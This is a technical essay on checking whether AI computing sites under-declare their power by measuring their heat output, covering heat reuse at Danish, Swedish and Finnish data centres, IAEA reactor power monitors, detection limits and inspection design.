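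Adding a heat pump can also raise a site's power draw. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) considers a hypothetical pump at a Swedish computing centre that delivers 3 kW of heat for each kilowatt of electricity and would raise the centre's PUE from 1.03 to 1.33. The same increase at the example site, which has 87 MW of IT power, would add 26 MW with no new servers.

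### What an annual ratio hides

The usual measure of heat reuse is the energy reuse factor, which *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* defines as:

energy reuse factor = reused heat ÷ total heat

Its survey of German computing centres found values from 0 to 20 percent. Without a heat pump, the example site's factor is 22.5 percent over the year, but 40 percent in winter and 5 percent in summer.

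An inspector who knew only the annual figure might add 22.5 MW to the heat from the coolers in every month. That would give 82.5 MW in winter and 117.5 MW in summer, although the site draws 100 MW all year. If the undeclared turbine ran only in winter, the winter estimate would be 102.5 MW, which would seem to match the declared power. The inspector needs readings of sold and rejected heat from the same hours.

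A related measure can cause a different mistake. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025) defines energy reuse effectiveness, or ERE, as:

ERE = (facility power − reused heat) ÷ IT power

For the example site, the annual ERE is (100 − 22.5) ÷ 87, or 0.89. Someone who mistook it for a PUE and multiplied it by the IT power would get a facility total of 77.5 MW instead of 100 MW. The mistake is easy to catch here because a PUE can't be below 1, but an ERE of 1.05 would look like an ordinary PUE.

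### What real projects deliver

Few data centers sell heat so far. B.T.'s *Få datacentre udnytter den ellers ventede overskudsvarme* (2026) reports that, of Denmark's roughly 50 data centers, the Danish Energy Agency knows of four that reuse their heat. The industry association counts seven, with two more on the way. In the Copenhagen area, data centers supplied 990 MWh in 2025, about 0.01% of the network's heat, according to PlanEnergi.

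Of the four best-known cases below, only Odense has published enough to estimate what share of its heat a site sells.

| Project | Heat delivered or planned | Share of site heat over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Odense (Meta) | 275 GWh in 2024, including pump electricity and other sources | At most 36–40% |
| Stockholm (20 suppliers) | More than 100 GWh in 2022 | Unknown |
| Hamina (Google) | 5 MW heat pump system, supplying heat since late 2025 | Unknown, probably small |
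| Helsinki area (Microsoft) | About 800 GWh a year planned | 75% planned, none delivered as of May 2026 |

Fjernvarme Fyn Produktion, which buys heat from Meta's data center in Odense, reports in its *Årsrapport 2024* (2025) that its heat pumps delivered 990 terajoules (275 GWh) of heat and used 70 GWh of electricity. The other 205 GWh came from Meta, a sewage works and the utility's own power plant site. Meta reports that the data center used 569 GWh of electricity that year. Even if all 205 GWh came from Meta, that would be only 36 percent of the data center's heat. Failing to subtract the pumps' electricity would raise the figure to 48 percent.

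The buyer's published figures are inconsistent. Fjernvarme Fyn Produktion's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) gives 1,064 terajoules for 2024 instead of 990, which would raise the upper limit to 40 percent. For 2025 it reports 1,133 terajoules and a COP of 4.0. It puts the pumps' electricity at 78,532 MWh, or 283 terajoules, but elsewhere gives 221 terajoules. These figures appear in the management review, which the auditor's opinion does not cover. The utility's separate readings for Meta's pipe would be much better evidence, if an inspector could get them.

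Ramboll's design called for 215 GWh of heat a year from the data center alone, equal to about 38 percent of the electricity the data center used in 2024. All three heat sources together supplied less than that, according to the first annual report.

Meta's water withdrawal in Odense fell by 21 percent in 2024, from 371 to 292 million litres, while its electricity use rose by 51 GWh, or 10 percent. Heat sales can't account for the drop in water withdrawal. The heat pumps probably took about 45 GWh more heat from their sources than in 2023, which is less than the increase in electricity use, so the site still had at least as much heat to reject. Weather or a change in how Meta ran its cooling seems more likely.

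Stockholm's 20 waste-heat suppliers delivered an average of about 0.6 MW each in 2022. They may not all be data centers, since the buyer also invites supermarkets and factories to sell heat. Stockholm Exergi's *H&M* describes a data center that used its own cooling system, with two cooling towers, in 2011 and 2012 and began selling heat in 2013. An inspector who compared the towers' water use before and after the sales began could have wrongly concluded that the data center's load had dropped.

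Google says in *Our first offsite heat recovery project lands in Finland* that heat recovered from its Hamina data center will meet 80 percent of the local network's annual demand. That figure is a share of the heat the town needs, not of the heat the data center gives off. If the site drew 100 MW, a 5 MW heat pump system with a COP of 4 would remove less than 4 percent of its heat, even if it ran all year. CapMan (2026), whose infrastructure business owns the network, confirms that the plant is operating but gives no measured annual total.

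The largest project, in the Helsinki area, is also the easiest to misread. In May 2026, Fortum started heat plants beside two Microsoft data center sites, but the plants were drawing heat from outdoor air and electric boilers (Fortum, 2026). Microsoft's waste heat will arrive in stages from 2027. An inspector who treated the plants' early output as server heat would have inferred a computing load from heat the servers had not supplied.

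Fortum expects the two sites eventually to supply about 800 GWh of heat a year, or 40 percent of an annual demand of 2 TWh. Eurelectric's *Microsoft data centers provide 40% of Fortum's electricity-based district heating* says the network will use about 75 percent of the sites' waste heat. These figures imply that the sites will give off an average of 90 to 120 MW, depending on whether the 800 GWh includes the heat pumps' electricity. The plants' heat store holds 800 MWh, enough to shift a 40 MW delivery by 20 hours, so it could distort a daily comparison but would have little effect on a monthly one.

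A second project may provide a similar test. Helen, Helsinki's energy company, has agreed to take heat from a planned OnZero data center starting in 2027 (Helen, 2026). The facility could eventually supply more than 500,000 MWh a year, an average of more than 57 MW.

### When fuel heat shares the pipe

If an on-site generator and the servers feed heat into the same pipe, the inspector cannot exclude the generator's waste heat just by drawing a boundary between them. Suppose the example site openly generates 20 of its 100 MW with a gas turbine and recovers 20 MW of heat from the exhaust. The network still takes 40 MW, but half of that is now exhaust heat, so the coolers have to reject 80 MW of the heat from the site's electricity use. Adding sold and rejected heat gives 120 MW, which is 20 MW more than the 100 MW of electricity the site uses. This false surplus is as large as the undeclared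 turbine in the earlier example.

To correct this, the inspector has to meter the exhaust heat before it joins the server heat. Fuel records set an upper limit on the exhaust heat, since a turbine that burns 50 MW of gas to make 20 MW of electricity can add at most 30 MW to the pipe. The UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre says data center heat usually reaches 50 °C at most, so hotter water has probably passed through a heat pump or picked up heat from another source.

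Some designs mix the servers' heat with heat from other equipment. CORDIS's *Innovative waste heat recovery experiment in Sweden* describes servers whose heat warms the air entering a set of fuel cells, which then supply a heating network with water at 95 °C. A meter on that supply can't show how much of the heat came from the servers.

Absorption chillers create a similar problem within the site. They chill water using heat instead of most of the electricity a compressor would need, and *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* describes a version that runs on server heat. If such a chiller uses 10 MW of heat from the servers' hot water to remove 7 MW from the hall's air, it rejects all 17 MW. An inspector who recorded the 10 MW as reused heat and then added the 17 MW would count the 10 MW twice. If turbine exhaust supplied the 10 MW instead, only 7 MW of the rejected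 heat would come from the hall.

The power-generating unit in *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* could also make a facility appear to use more power than it declared. If the unit turned 10 MW of server heat into 1 MW of electricity and sent that back to the servers, they would give off 1 MW more heat than the grid supplied in power, even with no undeclared power source. The inspector would have to count the returned electricity as an input to the servers or include the unit within the boundary used to compare power and heat.

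## Whose instruments and records would the check rest on?

The operator usually already has the readings an inspector needs to separate turbine heat from server heat, or to subtract a heat pump's electricity. Using them is cheap and quick, but the operator also supplied the declared power, so the inspector may end up comparing two figures from the same source.

A heat figure is a useful check on a power figure only if whatever made the power figure wrong probably didn't affect the heat figure too. Suppose a power meter and a heat meter each have a 5 percent chance of missing an undeclared load. If their failures are independent, both miss it 0.25 percent of the time. But if one person can edit both records, both could miss it nearly 5 percent of the time, and the heat meter adds almost nothing.

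### What makes a reading independent?

The heat and electricity readings can share a fault even if everyone is honest. For example, one control system may store both and lose the same hours of data. The worst case is a heat figure that someone has scaled to match the electricity meter, because it is then just a copy of the meter's reading.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a sensible practice for this. According to its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), when inspectors can't easily reach some material, they often guard it with two devices, such as a seal and a camera, that don't fail in the same way and can't be tampered with in the same way.

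A low reading helps to hide a load, so the best outside record is one kept by a party that loses money when the reading is too low.

| Record | Who controls it | Who has a reason to notice a low reading | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's control system | The operator | Perhaps nobody outside the site | Any pipe the operator doesn't meter |
| Water bill | The utility | The utility, which loses revenue | Dry cooling, private wells, unbilled connections |
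| Heat sales | The buyer, the seller or both | Mainly the seller, who is also the operator | Heat that the site's own coolers reject |
| Permits | A public authority, using the operator's application | Anyone who can count the equipment | How hard the equipment is working |
| Sealed instruments | The inspector | The inspector | Unmetered pipes and warm air |

The water utility has the best incentive of the outside parties to keep good records, but the unbilled connections in Fayette County show that a utility's records can still be poor.

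These outside records may be good enough for a regulator checking a company in its own country. They are much weaker if the state wants to hide a load, since it may own the water utility or the heat network and can pressure the permit office. Seismic sensors avoid this problem because they don't rely on anyone's records. Koopmanschap and Barten mention that these sensors can detect vibrations from cooling compressors and fans. An inspector might be able to use them from outside the site, but they would probably show only that the machines were running.

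### The reactor power monitor

The closest working precedent is the IAEA's advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which measures the heat from research reactors. These reactors produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, and generally make no electricity. Temperature and ultrasonic flow sensors sit on the loop that cools the reactor's core. The monitor uses their readings to calculate the rate at which heat leaves, and adds this up over time to get the total energy. Inspectors compare the result with the power the operator declared.

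The IAEA cares about the energy because it limits how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Producing 1 MW of heat for a day takes the fission of about one gram of uranium. Each fission also releases neutrons, and some of these turn other uranium atoms into plutonium. A common rule of thumb for reactors that run on natural uranium is:

plutonium in grams ≈ 0.9 × power in MW × days at that power

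A 25 MW reactor that runs all year could therefore make about 8.2 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This fits with Curtis, Gitau and colleagues (2013), who report in *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* that the IAEA considers 25 MW the minimum power for making a significant quantity in a year, and that research reactors above this size typically have the monitor.

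If the operator declared 25 MW but ran the reactor at 30 MW, it could make another 1.6 kilograms of plutonium a year. The monitor would show the extra heat, but not what the neutrons had hit. The amount of plutonium depends on the fuel and what else is in the core, so the heat gives only an upper limit. A data center's heat similarly gives an upper limit on how much computation it did.

At research reactors, measuring heat has an advantage over measuring radiation. Operators often rearrange the core, which changes the radiation that reaches a detector but not the relation between coolant flow, temperature and heat. Similarly, the operator of a computing site can replace every chip without the inspector having to recalibrate the instruments on the cooling pipes.

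Reid, Anzelon and Budlong-Sylvester (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, add that many reactors have enough safety margin to run above their official power. Doing so takes more coolant and more heat rejection, so they suggest that inspectors study the heat exchangers too. States must also update a reactor's design information when they increase its capacity to remove heat. A similar rule for computing sites would require operators to report new chillers, and inspectors could check those reports against satellite images.

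### Which reactors have one?

The IAEA applies safeguards to more than 150 research reactors and similar test assemblies, but Reid and colleagues say it measures heat at only "a limited number of high power research reactors". At those reactors, it uses its own temperature sensors and acoustic flow meters. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agency consider extending the method to smaller reactors.

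Many small reactors have no pumped cooling loop. Curtis and colleagues note that a common design, the TRIGA, can run at up to 2 MW with only the natural circulation of water in its pool. For these reactors, an inspector would have to adapt the monitor or use something else, such as an antineutrino detector, which wasn't ready when they wrote. Computing buildings cooled by outside air present the same problem.

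The other obstacle is cost. Curtis and colleagues concluded that the expense of developing, installing and maintaining such equipment would probably discourage its use at the smaller nuclear sites they studied. Cost seems much less important for large AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 MW, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 per H100. On those figures, a 100 MW site would hold about $3 billion worth of chips, so even a very expensive set of flow meters would add little to the total cost.

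The nuclear cases also show how much a heat check can miss. Reid and colleagues list six states reported to the United Nations Security Council for breaking their safeguards agreements between 1991 and 2010. Many of these cases involved misusing research reactors, including secretly irradiating material for laboratory-scale plutonium experiments. A 1 percent error in measuring the heat from a 25 MW reactor corresponds to about 80 grams of plutonium a year, so the check could easily miss an experiment that needed a few grams.

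### Keeping the record honest

The IAEA puts the computer and electronics for its unattended monitors in a cabinet designed to show whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors can also seal the enclosures that protect the signals on their way to the cabinet, because securing the computer doesn't help if someone feeds it false readings. A backup power supply covers short outages. Before installing a system, the agency tests it at headquarters for at least 90 days with simulated signals. A system that sends its data to the IAEA over a network must encrypt them.

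Seals give the inspector a good chance of discovering a break-in afterwards, though they don't prevent one. That is enough if the operator would rather keep the load hidden than face questions about a broken seal.

The declaration also needs protection from later changes. Operators in parts of the uranium industry file their declarations in an electronic mailbox, and Reid and colleagues propose the same for research reactors. Each day, the operator would enter the previous day's operations and the next day's plans into an IAEA system that only the agency can open, so the operator could not rewrite the record once an inspector asked about it. A computing site could file its hourly power the same way, before anyone collected the heat readings.

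Continuous records are particularly important because inspectors rarely arrive unannounced. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, according to Curtis and colleagues, states usually get at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection and often know the schedule months ahead. An operator could switch off an undeclared computing load in seconds, so a heat reading from an announced visit is useful for calibrating instruments but is little evidence of the facility's power use over the previous month.

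The IAEA's *Verifying the Research*, a 2019 article, says that inspectors can adjust how often they visit once they know how much plutonium a reactor has made, which saves time for the agency and the operator. The 2011 handbook also lists fewer inspections and less intrusion among the benefits of unattended monitors. Neither source gives the power monitor's accuracy or the number of visits it has saved. The precedent is good evidence that states will accept an inspector's instruments on a cooling loop, but it doesn't show how small an undeclared load those instruments would detect.

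### What the law already collects

A regulator may be able to start from existing reports. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report annual totals to a European database. The totals include all energy used, IT energy, water taken in and waste heat reused, along with the average temperature of the waste heat.

These figures nearly make a heat balance, but they omit the heat that the site's own coolers reject. If the example site reported 876 GWh of electricity and 197 GWh of reused heat, a regulator would know that about 679 GWh should have left some other way, but would have no reading to compare with it. The water figure helps only if the regulator knows how the site cools itself. All of the figures also come from the operator, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

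The public sees even less, because the regulation keeps figures for individual data centers confidential and allows only totals for larger areas to be published. The underlying directive also exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, which are among the sites another state would most want to check.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as parliament passed it in 2023, comes closer to requiring the missing quantity. Companies that use more than 2.5 GWh of energy a year must report their waste heat to a national platform, which is meant to help possible buyers find heat. They report the annual amount, the maximum thermal power, the average temperature and how the available heat varies over the year. An inspector would find the profile over the year more useful than an annual total, but the operator would still be the one reporting it and could calculate it from the electricity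 bill. Heat calculated that way would be bound to agree with the declared power.

Even disclosure of water use has met resistance in the United States. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required data centers to report their water use. He objected to imposing rigid reporting requirements on the industry before the state understood their effects.

### What proposed AI agreements ask for

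Proposals for checking international AI agreements mention heat fairly often, but usually as a way to find hidden sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call infrared images particularly promising for this because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. They also suggest looking for specialized cooling units in satellite images, but acknowledge that an operator could conceal the cooling, for instance by sending the heat into a large body of water. Their hopes for infrared seem too optimistic, because a thermal camera detects little of a site's heat.

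Wasil and colleagues treat energy monitoring as a separate method. One state could obtain another's grid data through espionage, or use devices to measure activity on the grid, and then roughly estimate from the energy used how much computing a site had done. They warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Their list of things to check during a visit to a data center includes chip identifiers, activity logs and signs of tampering, but not coolant or heat, and they don't suggest comparing the energy with the heat.

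Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more doubtful. They note that some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might distinguish their data centers from others. But other powerful chips can be cooled with air, and they expect that a state could hide the difference in cooling equipment fairly easily.

Scher and Thiergart are also skeptical of finding sites by their power use. They estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to stand out. A state could link 20 such sites for one large training run. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a given amount of computing needs less power over time. They would therefore put more effort into tracking the chips from the factory.

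That is a strong argument against using heat to search a whole country, but it is much weaker at a known site, where the inspector has a declared power and wants to know whether the site's actual power matches it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closest to proposing the check. It would place sensors for power, temperature and electromagnetic signals near AI chips to test whether declared work accounts for all the computing. According to a footnote, inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could "sanity check" the measured power against the cooling infrastructure and heat emissions.

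This is the right idea, but the proposal doesn't specify which pipes to measure, what to do about heat that escapes into the air, or how large a mismatch should count as suspicious. None of the three proposals includes a heat balance in its discussion of energy and cooling.

More recent work has concentrated on electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computing that a record of power draw would allow. It notes that a sensor beside the rack, such as a power meter or a thermal camera, can send its readings to the inspector without using any chip or software that the operator controls. A flow meter and two thermometers could have the same advantage. The bound depends on an accurate power record, and these instruments would also help check that record, because power from a second feed that bypasses the meter would still warm the coolant.

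### What could the readings give away?

Operators reasonably object that power and heat readings can reveal how they run their business. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while the load from a chatbot tends to rise and fall with its users' daily routines. Someone with hourly heat readings might be able to tell when a company started a large run, how long it took and whether it kept failing. Competitors would also like to know how many of the company's expensive machines sit idle.

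It is unclear how much anyone could learn beyond this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes matching detailed patterns of power draw to particular kinds of work, which evidently assumes that the patterns contain useful information. Scher and Thiergart expect such classification to be difficult if the operator is trying to defeat it.

Coolant measurements reveal less about a site's computing than electrical measurements do, because coolant responds slowly. If the example site's loop held 3.8 million litres, like each building's at Abilene, and pumped 2.4 cubic metres a second, the water would take about 26 minutes to go round. Mixing along the way would blur the rapid changes that might identify a program. A sensor on a single rack would reveal far more, so an inspector who wants only the site's total should measure the main pipes.

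The inspector can also ask for less detail. A 90-day average of the heat reveals little that the operator hasn't already disclosed by declaring its average power. But averaging also hides short loads. An undeclared 20 MW load that ran for nine days would add only 2 MW to the average.

Averaging flow and temperature difference separately over time causes errors, just as it does across an uneven coil. Suppose the coolant flows at 3 cubic metres a second and warms by 10 °C for half the day, then flows at 1 cubic metre a second and warms by 6 °C for the other half. The true average heat is about 75 MW, but multiplying the average flow by the average temperature difference gives only 67 MW. The instrument therefore has to calculate the heat every minute or so and add up the results, even if the inspector sees only the total.

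A sealed computer could do this and avoid most of the trade-off. The operator would enter its declared power for each hour, and the computer would subtract this from the measured heat after allowing for storage and known losses. It would report to the inspector only whether the residual had exceeded an agreed limit on any day, so the inspector would get a daily check without seeing the daily load. If the declaration were honest, even the residuals would be mostly measurement error, which should be of little use to a competitor.

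Both sides would have to trust the computer that adds up the heat readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they agree on a simple, open design, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. Inspectors could read the logs on site with the owner watching, as the IAEA does. The paper's proposal also needs secure computers powerful enough to repeat parts of an AI company's work, but adding up heat readings takes only a very cheap chip, which should be much easier for both sides to examine.

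Resolving a mismatch reported by the computer is harder, because the inspector would need the detailed readings to tell an undeclared turbine from a dirty flow meter, and the operator would have to give up some privacy to show that it had done nothing wrong. The two sides could keep those readings in the cabinet, sealed by both, and agree in advance on what would justify opening it.

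## How large an undeclared load could the heat check miss?

Before a sealed computer can report a mismatch, the two sides have to agree on how large an unexplained difference between measured heat and declared power counts as one. The limit has to be high enough that measurement error doesn't trigger alarms at honest sites, but raising it lets larger undeclared loads go undetected. With good coolant meters, the smallest undeclared load an inspector can expect to detect is about 6 MW at a 100 MW site, or about 59 MW at a 1 GW site. A load of 59 MW is enough to run roughly 15,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

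### From a residual to a detectable load

Because of measurement error, the residual (the power inferred from heat minus the declared power) is almost never exactly zero, even at an honest site. Its standard error is the typical size of that measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, about two thirds of an honest site's residuals fall within one standard error of zero. Most of the error comes from the heat measurement. If the error is 2 percent for the heat measurement and 0.5 percent for the electricity meter, the combined error is only 2.06 percent.

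Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of test. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines "material unaccounted for" as the opening stock plus additions, minus removals and the closing stock. At plants that process powders and liquids, inspectors expect a nonzero figure even when nothing is missing, so they compare the figure with its standard error.

The inspector then chooses a false-alarm rate, the chance that an accurate declaration sets off an alarm. For a rate of 5 percent, the alarm level is 1.64 standard errors. A load exactly that large would set off the alarm only half the time, because random error is as likely to lower the residual as to raise it. To detect a load 90 percent of the time, the inspector needs it to exceed the alarm level by another 1.28 standard errors:

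smallest detectable load = (1.64 + 1.28) × standard error ≈ 2.9 × standard error

With a standard error of 2 MW, the alarm level is 3.3 MW and the smallest detectable load is 5.9 MW. A 2 MW load would still set off the alarm about a quarter of the time.

The alarm level and the detectable load are different but easy to confuse. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an article from the American standards institute NIST, credits the chemist Lloyd Currie with separating the two in 1968. Currie had found that published definitions of "detection limit", applied to the same measurement, gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

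Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports an estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. With a 1 percent error, the detectable loss would be 246 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than 30 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA wants to detect. Miller used 3.29 standard errors, which corresponds to 95 percent detection. Lyman says a diversion would have to exceed 246 kilograms before inspectors could be 95 percent certain of it, but a measured shortfall of half that would already set off the alarm.

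With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, most alarms will be false if few sites have undeclared loads. Suppose inspectors test 100 sites, and one has an undeclared load that they would detect 90 percent of the time. On average, they would get about five false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about 15 percent of alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would remove most of the false alarms, but it would raise the smallest detectable load from 5.9 to 8.7 MW.

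For plutonium, Lyman would instead accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detection. That could also work at a computing site if the first response to an alarm were only to recalibrate the meters.

### What each kind of evidence could detect

The standard errors in this table are assumptions based loosely on the accuracy given for each method in the earlier sections. The detectable loads are calculated for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a 90 percent detection rate.

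| Evidence | Assumed standard error | Detectable load at 100 MW | Detectable load at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant carrying all the heat, with excellent meters | 1% | 2.9 MW | 29 MW |
| Coolant and room heat, with good meters | 2% | 5.9 MW | 59 MW |
| Makeup and blowdown meters, with weather and tower records | 4% | 12 MW | 117 MW |
| Liquid loop only, with 5–20% of processor heat escaping | 5% | 15 MW | 146 MW |
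| Air leaving the coolers | 15% | 44 MW | 440 MW |
| Water bill alone | 20% | 59 MW | 585 MW |
| Count of cooling equipment | A factor of 1.3 | 116 MW | 1,160 MW |
| Thermal images | No published figure | Unknown | Unknown |

The equipment figure is based on Epoch AI's IT power estimates, 80 percent of which it expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. On a logarithmic scale, this makes one standard error a factor of about 1.3, and 2.9 standard errors a factor of about 2.2. Counting a site's coolers would therefore reliably reveal undeclared power only if the site had more than twice the power it declared. Even then, the count would show only that the site could cool the extra load.

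Detecting the undeclared 20 MW turbine from the earlier examples requires a standard error of at most 6.8 MW. At a 100 MW site, that is 6.8 percent, which several of these methods can achieve. The percentage error must be smaller at a larger site. At 1 GW, the limit is 0.7 percent, about the best that the accurate instruments on Singapore's list could achieve in a simple pipe.

### How many chips is 59 MW?

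A chip's power rating leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Epoch AI multiplies the rating by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the peak PUE, a combined factor of 2.44. SemiAnalysis gives a rating of 1.2 kW for a chip in Nvidia's GB200 system, so each chip accounts for about 2.9 kW of facility power.

The rating of the newer Vera Rubin chips is less certain. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet assumes 1.8 kW per chip in a four-chip version for scientific computing, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2.3 kW. The PUE should be lower than for older systems. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives 1.1 for Vera Rubin and 1.25 for Blackwell.

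The manufacturer Foxconn gives a figure that needs none of these multipliers. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that a 1 GW data center will hold up to 3,557 racks. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 256,000 chips, or 3.9 kW per chip.

| Chip and assumptions | Facility power per chip | Chips that 59 MW could run |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell at 1.2 kW, PUE 1.4 | 2.9 kW | 20,000 |
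| Rubin at 1.8 kW, PUE 1.1 | 3.5 kW | 17,000 |
| Rubin, from Foxconn's rack count | 3.9 kW | 15,000 |
| Rubin at 2.3 kW, PUE 1.1 | 4.4 kW | 13,000 |
| Rubin at 2.3 kW, PUE 1.4 | 5.6 kW | 11,000 |

The Rubin calculations that use Epoch AI's multipliers assume the same server and IT overheads as for Blackwell. Foxconn's figure falls in the middle of the range, so 15,000 chips seems a reasonable estimate. It could be too low if the operator runs the chips below full power. Nvidia says that running them at their most efficient setting allows up to 30 percent more chips on the same power, which would raise the estimate to nearly 20,000.

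One Rubin chip is worth almost nine of Nvidia's older H100s by the 8-bit performance measure that Epoch AI uses, so 15,000 Rubin chips match about 130,000 H100s. Even the 5.9 MW that could go undetected at a 100 MW site would run the equivalent of about 13,000 H100s. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty proposal that would have states search for hidden AI computing starts monitoring at 16 H100s. A heat check on a large site is far too imprecise to enforce that limit.

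*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that even an exact power record, on its own, only loosely limits how much hidden computing a site could have done.

### What more readings can fix

More readings reduce random error but leave bias unchanged:

(total error)² = (random error)² ÷ number of independent readings + (bias uncertainty)²

Suppose each reading has a random error of 5 percent, and the inspector thinks a bias of about 1 percent could remain after calibration.

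| Independent readings | Total error | Detectable load at 100 MW | Detectable load at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 15 MW | 149 MW |
| 100 | 1.1% | 3.3 MW | 33 MW |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.9 MW | 29 MW |

Nearly all the benefit of taking 10,000 readings comes from the first hundred. After those, the inspector would do better to spend the money on another calibration.

Dividing a large site into smaller parts can also help. The IAEA glossary quotes a rule that the size of an accounting area should depend on how accurately inspectors can close its balance. If a 1 GW site has ten buildings of 100 MW, each with its own power and heat meters and a 2 percent error, the inspector can detect an undeclared load as small as 5.9 MW in any one building, a tenth of the 59 MW limit for the whole site.

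Ten tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Lowering that chance to 5 percent for the whole site raises the smallest detectable load per building to about 7.7 MW.

An operator could also spread a 20 MW load evenly across ten buildings, at 2 MW each. No single building would look very suspicious, but the total might. If the ten heat meters have independent errors, the error in their sum is 6.3 MW and the inspector can detect an undeclared load of 18.5 MW across the site. If all ten use the same wrong value for the coolant's specific heat, their errors add up and the site's detection limit returns to 59 MW.

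### How a baseline helps

A constant bias does not matter when the inspector is only looking for a change. Suppose the coolant meters at the 100 MW site always read 3 percent low. The inspector measures 97 MW of heat and records a baseline ratio of heat to declared power of 0.97. If the undeclared turbine starts up, the heat reading rises to 116 MW and the ratio to 1.16. If the operator instead adds 20 MW and declares it, the ratio stays at 0.97.

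The smallest detectable change depends on how well the readings repeat. Assuming weekly averages repeat to within 0.5 percent, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 0.7 percent. The inspector can then detect a change of 2.1 MW at the 100 MW site and 21 MW at the 1 GW site. Comparing a week with a baseline averaged over many weeks reduces these limits to about 1.5 and 15 MW, because the baseline has very little error of its own. NIST's article gives detection limits for both cases, 4.65 standard errors for a pair of readings and 3.29 for a well-known background.

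So an inspector could detect a 20 MW turbine at a 1 GW site on the day it starts, or at least within a few weeks, even though measurement error would otherwise hide it. This works only if the bias is constant. Changes in the weather, the coolant flow or the cooling mode can alter the bias, so the inspector should compare periods with similar conditions.

An undeclared load that was there from the start is much harder to find. As in the Frontier example, an inspector who scales the heat readings to match the declared power builds that load into the baseline. This scaling also makes later loads look smaller. If the undeclared turbine was already running and the operator adds another 5 MW, the new load will look like 4.2 MW.

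The inspector therefore needs a baseline that does not depend on the declaration. The inspector can add a heater of known power to the coolant, or wait until the operator cuts the declared supply to a building for maintenance. Once that building has cooled down, its coolant should carry almost no heat. If it still carries 5 MW, something else is supplying power. An operator can defeat this second test by switching off the undeclared load too.

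A residual that was there from the start may also take a long time to explain. Lyman describes a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment. By 1994 about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for, and the instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, too much to rule out a diversion of 8 kilograms. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing and cleaning the old equipment and installing new equipment, and reduced the unaccounted-for amount to below 10 kilograms in 1996. Heat that escapes into the air could cause a similar dispute, though measuring it should be far cheaper.

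An undeclared load could also escape the check by growing slowly. If the inspector replaces the baseline every week, the load could grow by 0.5 MW a week without setting off an alarm for sudden changes, and after a year it would be 26 MW. An inspector who also kept the original baseline would detect the growth in about a month.

Inspectors also need to look at the results often enough. Lyman recounts that a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, ran for eight months before the plant's accounts gave the first sign of it in March 2005, although the operator had said that its accounting was almost real-time. By the time the operator found the leak, about 190 kilograms of plutonium had escaped from a pipe.

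### Four ways a declaration can be wrong

Suppose a site declares 100 MW. The table shows what perfect instruments would read in four situations.

| Situation | Real power | Electricity meter | Heat in the declared cooling plant | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator under-reports metered power | 120 MW | 120 MW | 120 MW | +20 MW |
| An unmetered source supplies part of the load | 120 MW | 100 MW | 120 MW | +20 MW |
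| A load has its own supply and its own cooling | 120 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 0 |
| The operator declares too much | 80 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW | −20 MW |

If an operator under-reports its metered power, an inspector who can see the utility's records will find the discrepancy there and hardly needs the heat check. If the inspector has only the operator's figure, coolant readings would reveal the extra 20 MW, as would good water records at a site with cooling towers, but a count of the coolers probably wouldn't.

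The heat check is most useful when the extra power comes from an unmetered source, because the heat then reflects the whole load and the meter reading does not. The inspector should compare the heat with both the declared power and the meter reading, since a mismatch with the meter suggests a second supply. The inspector could then look for that supply with thermal images or a site search.

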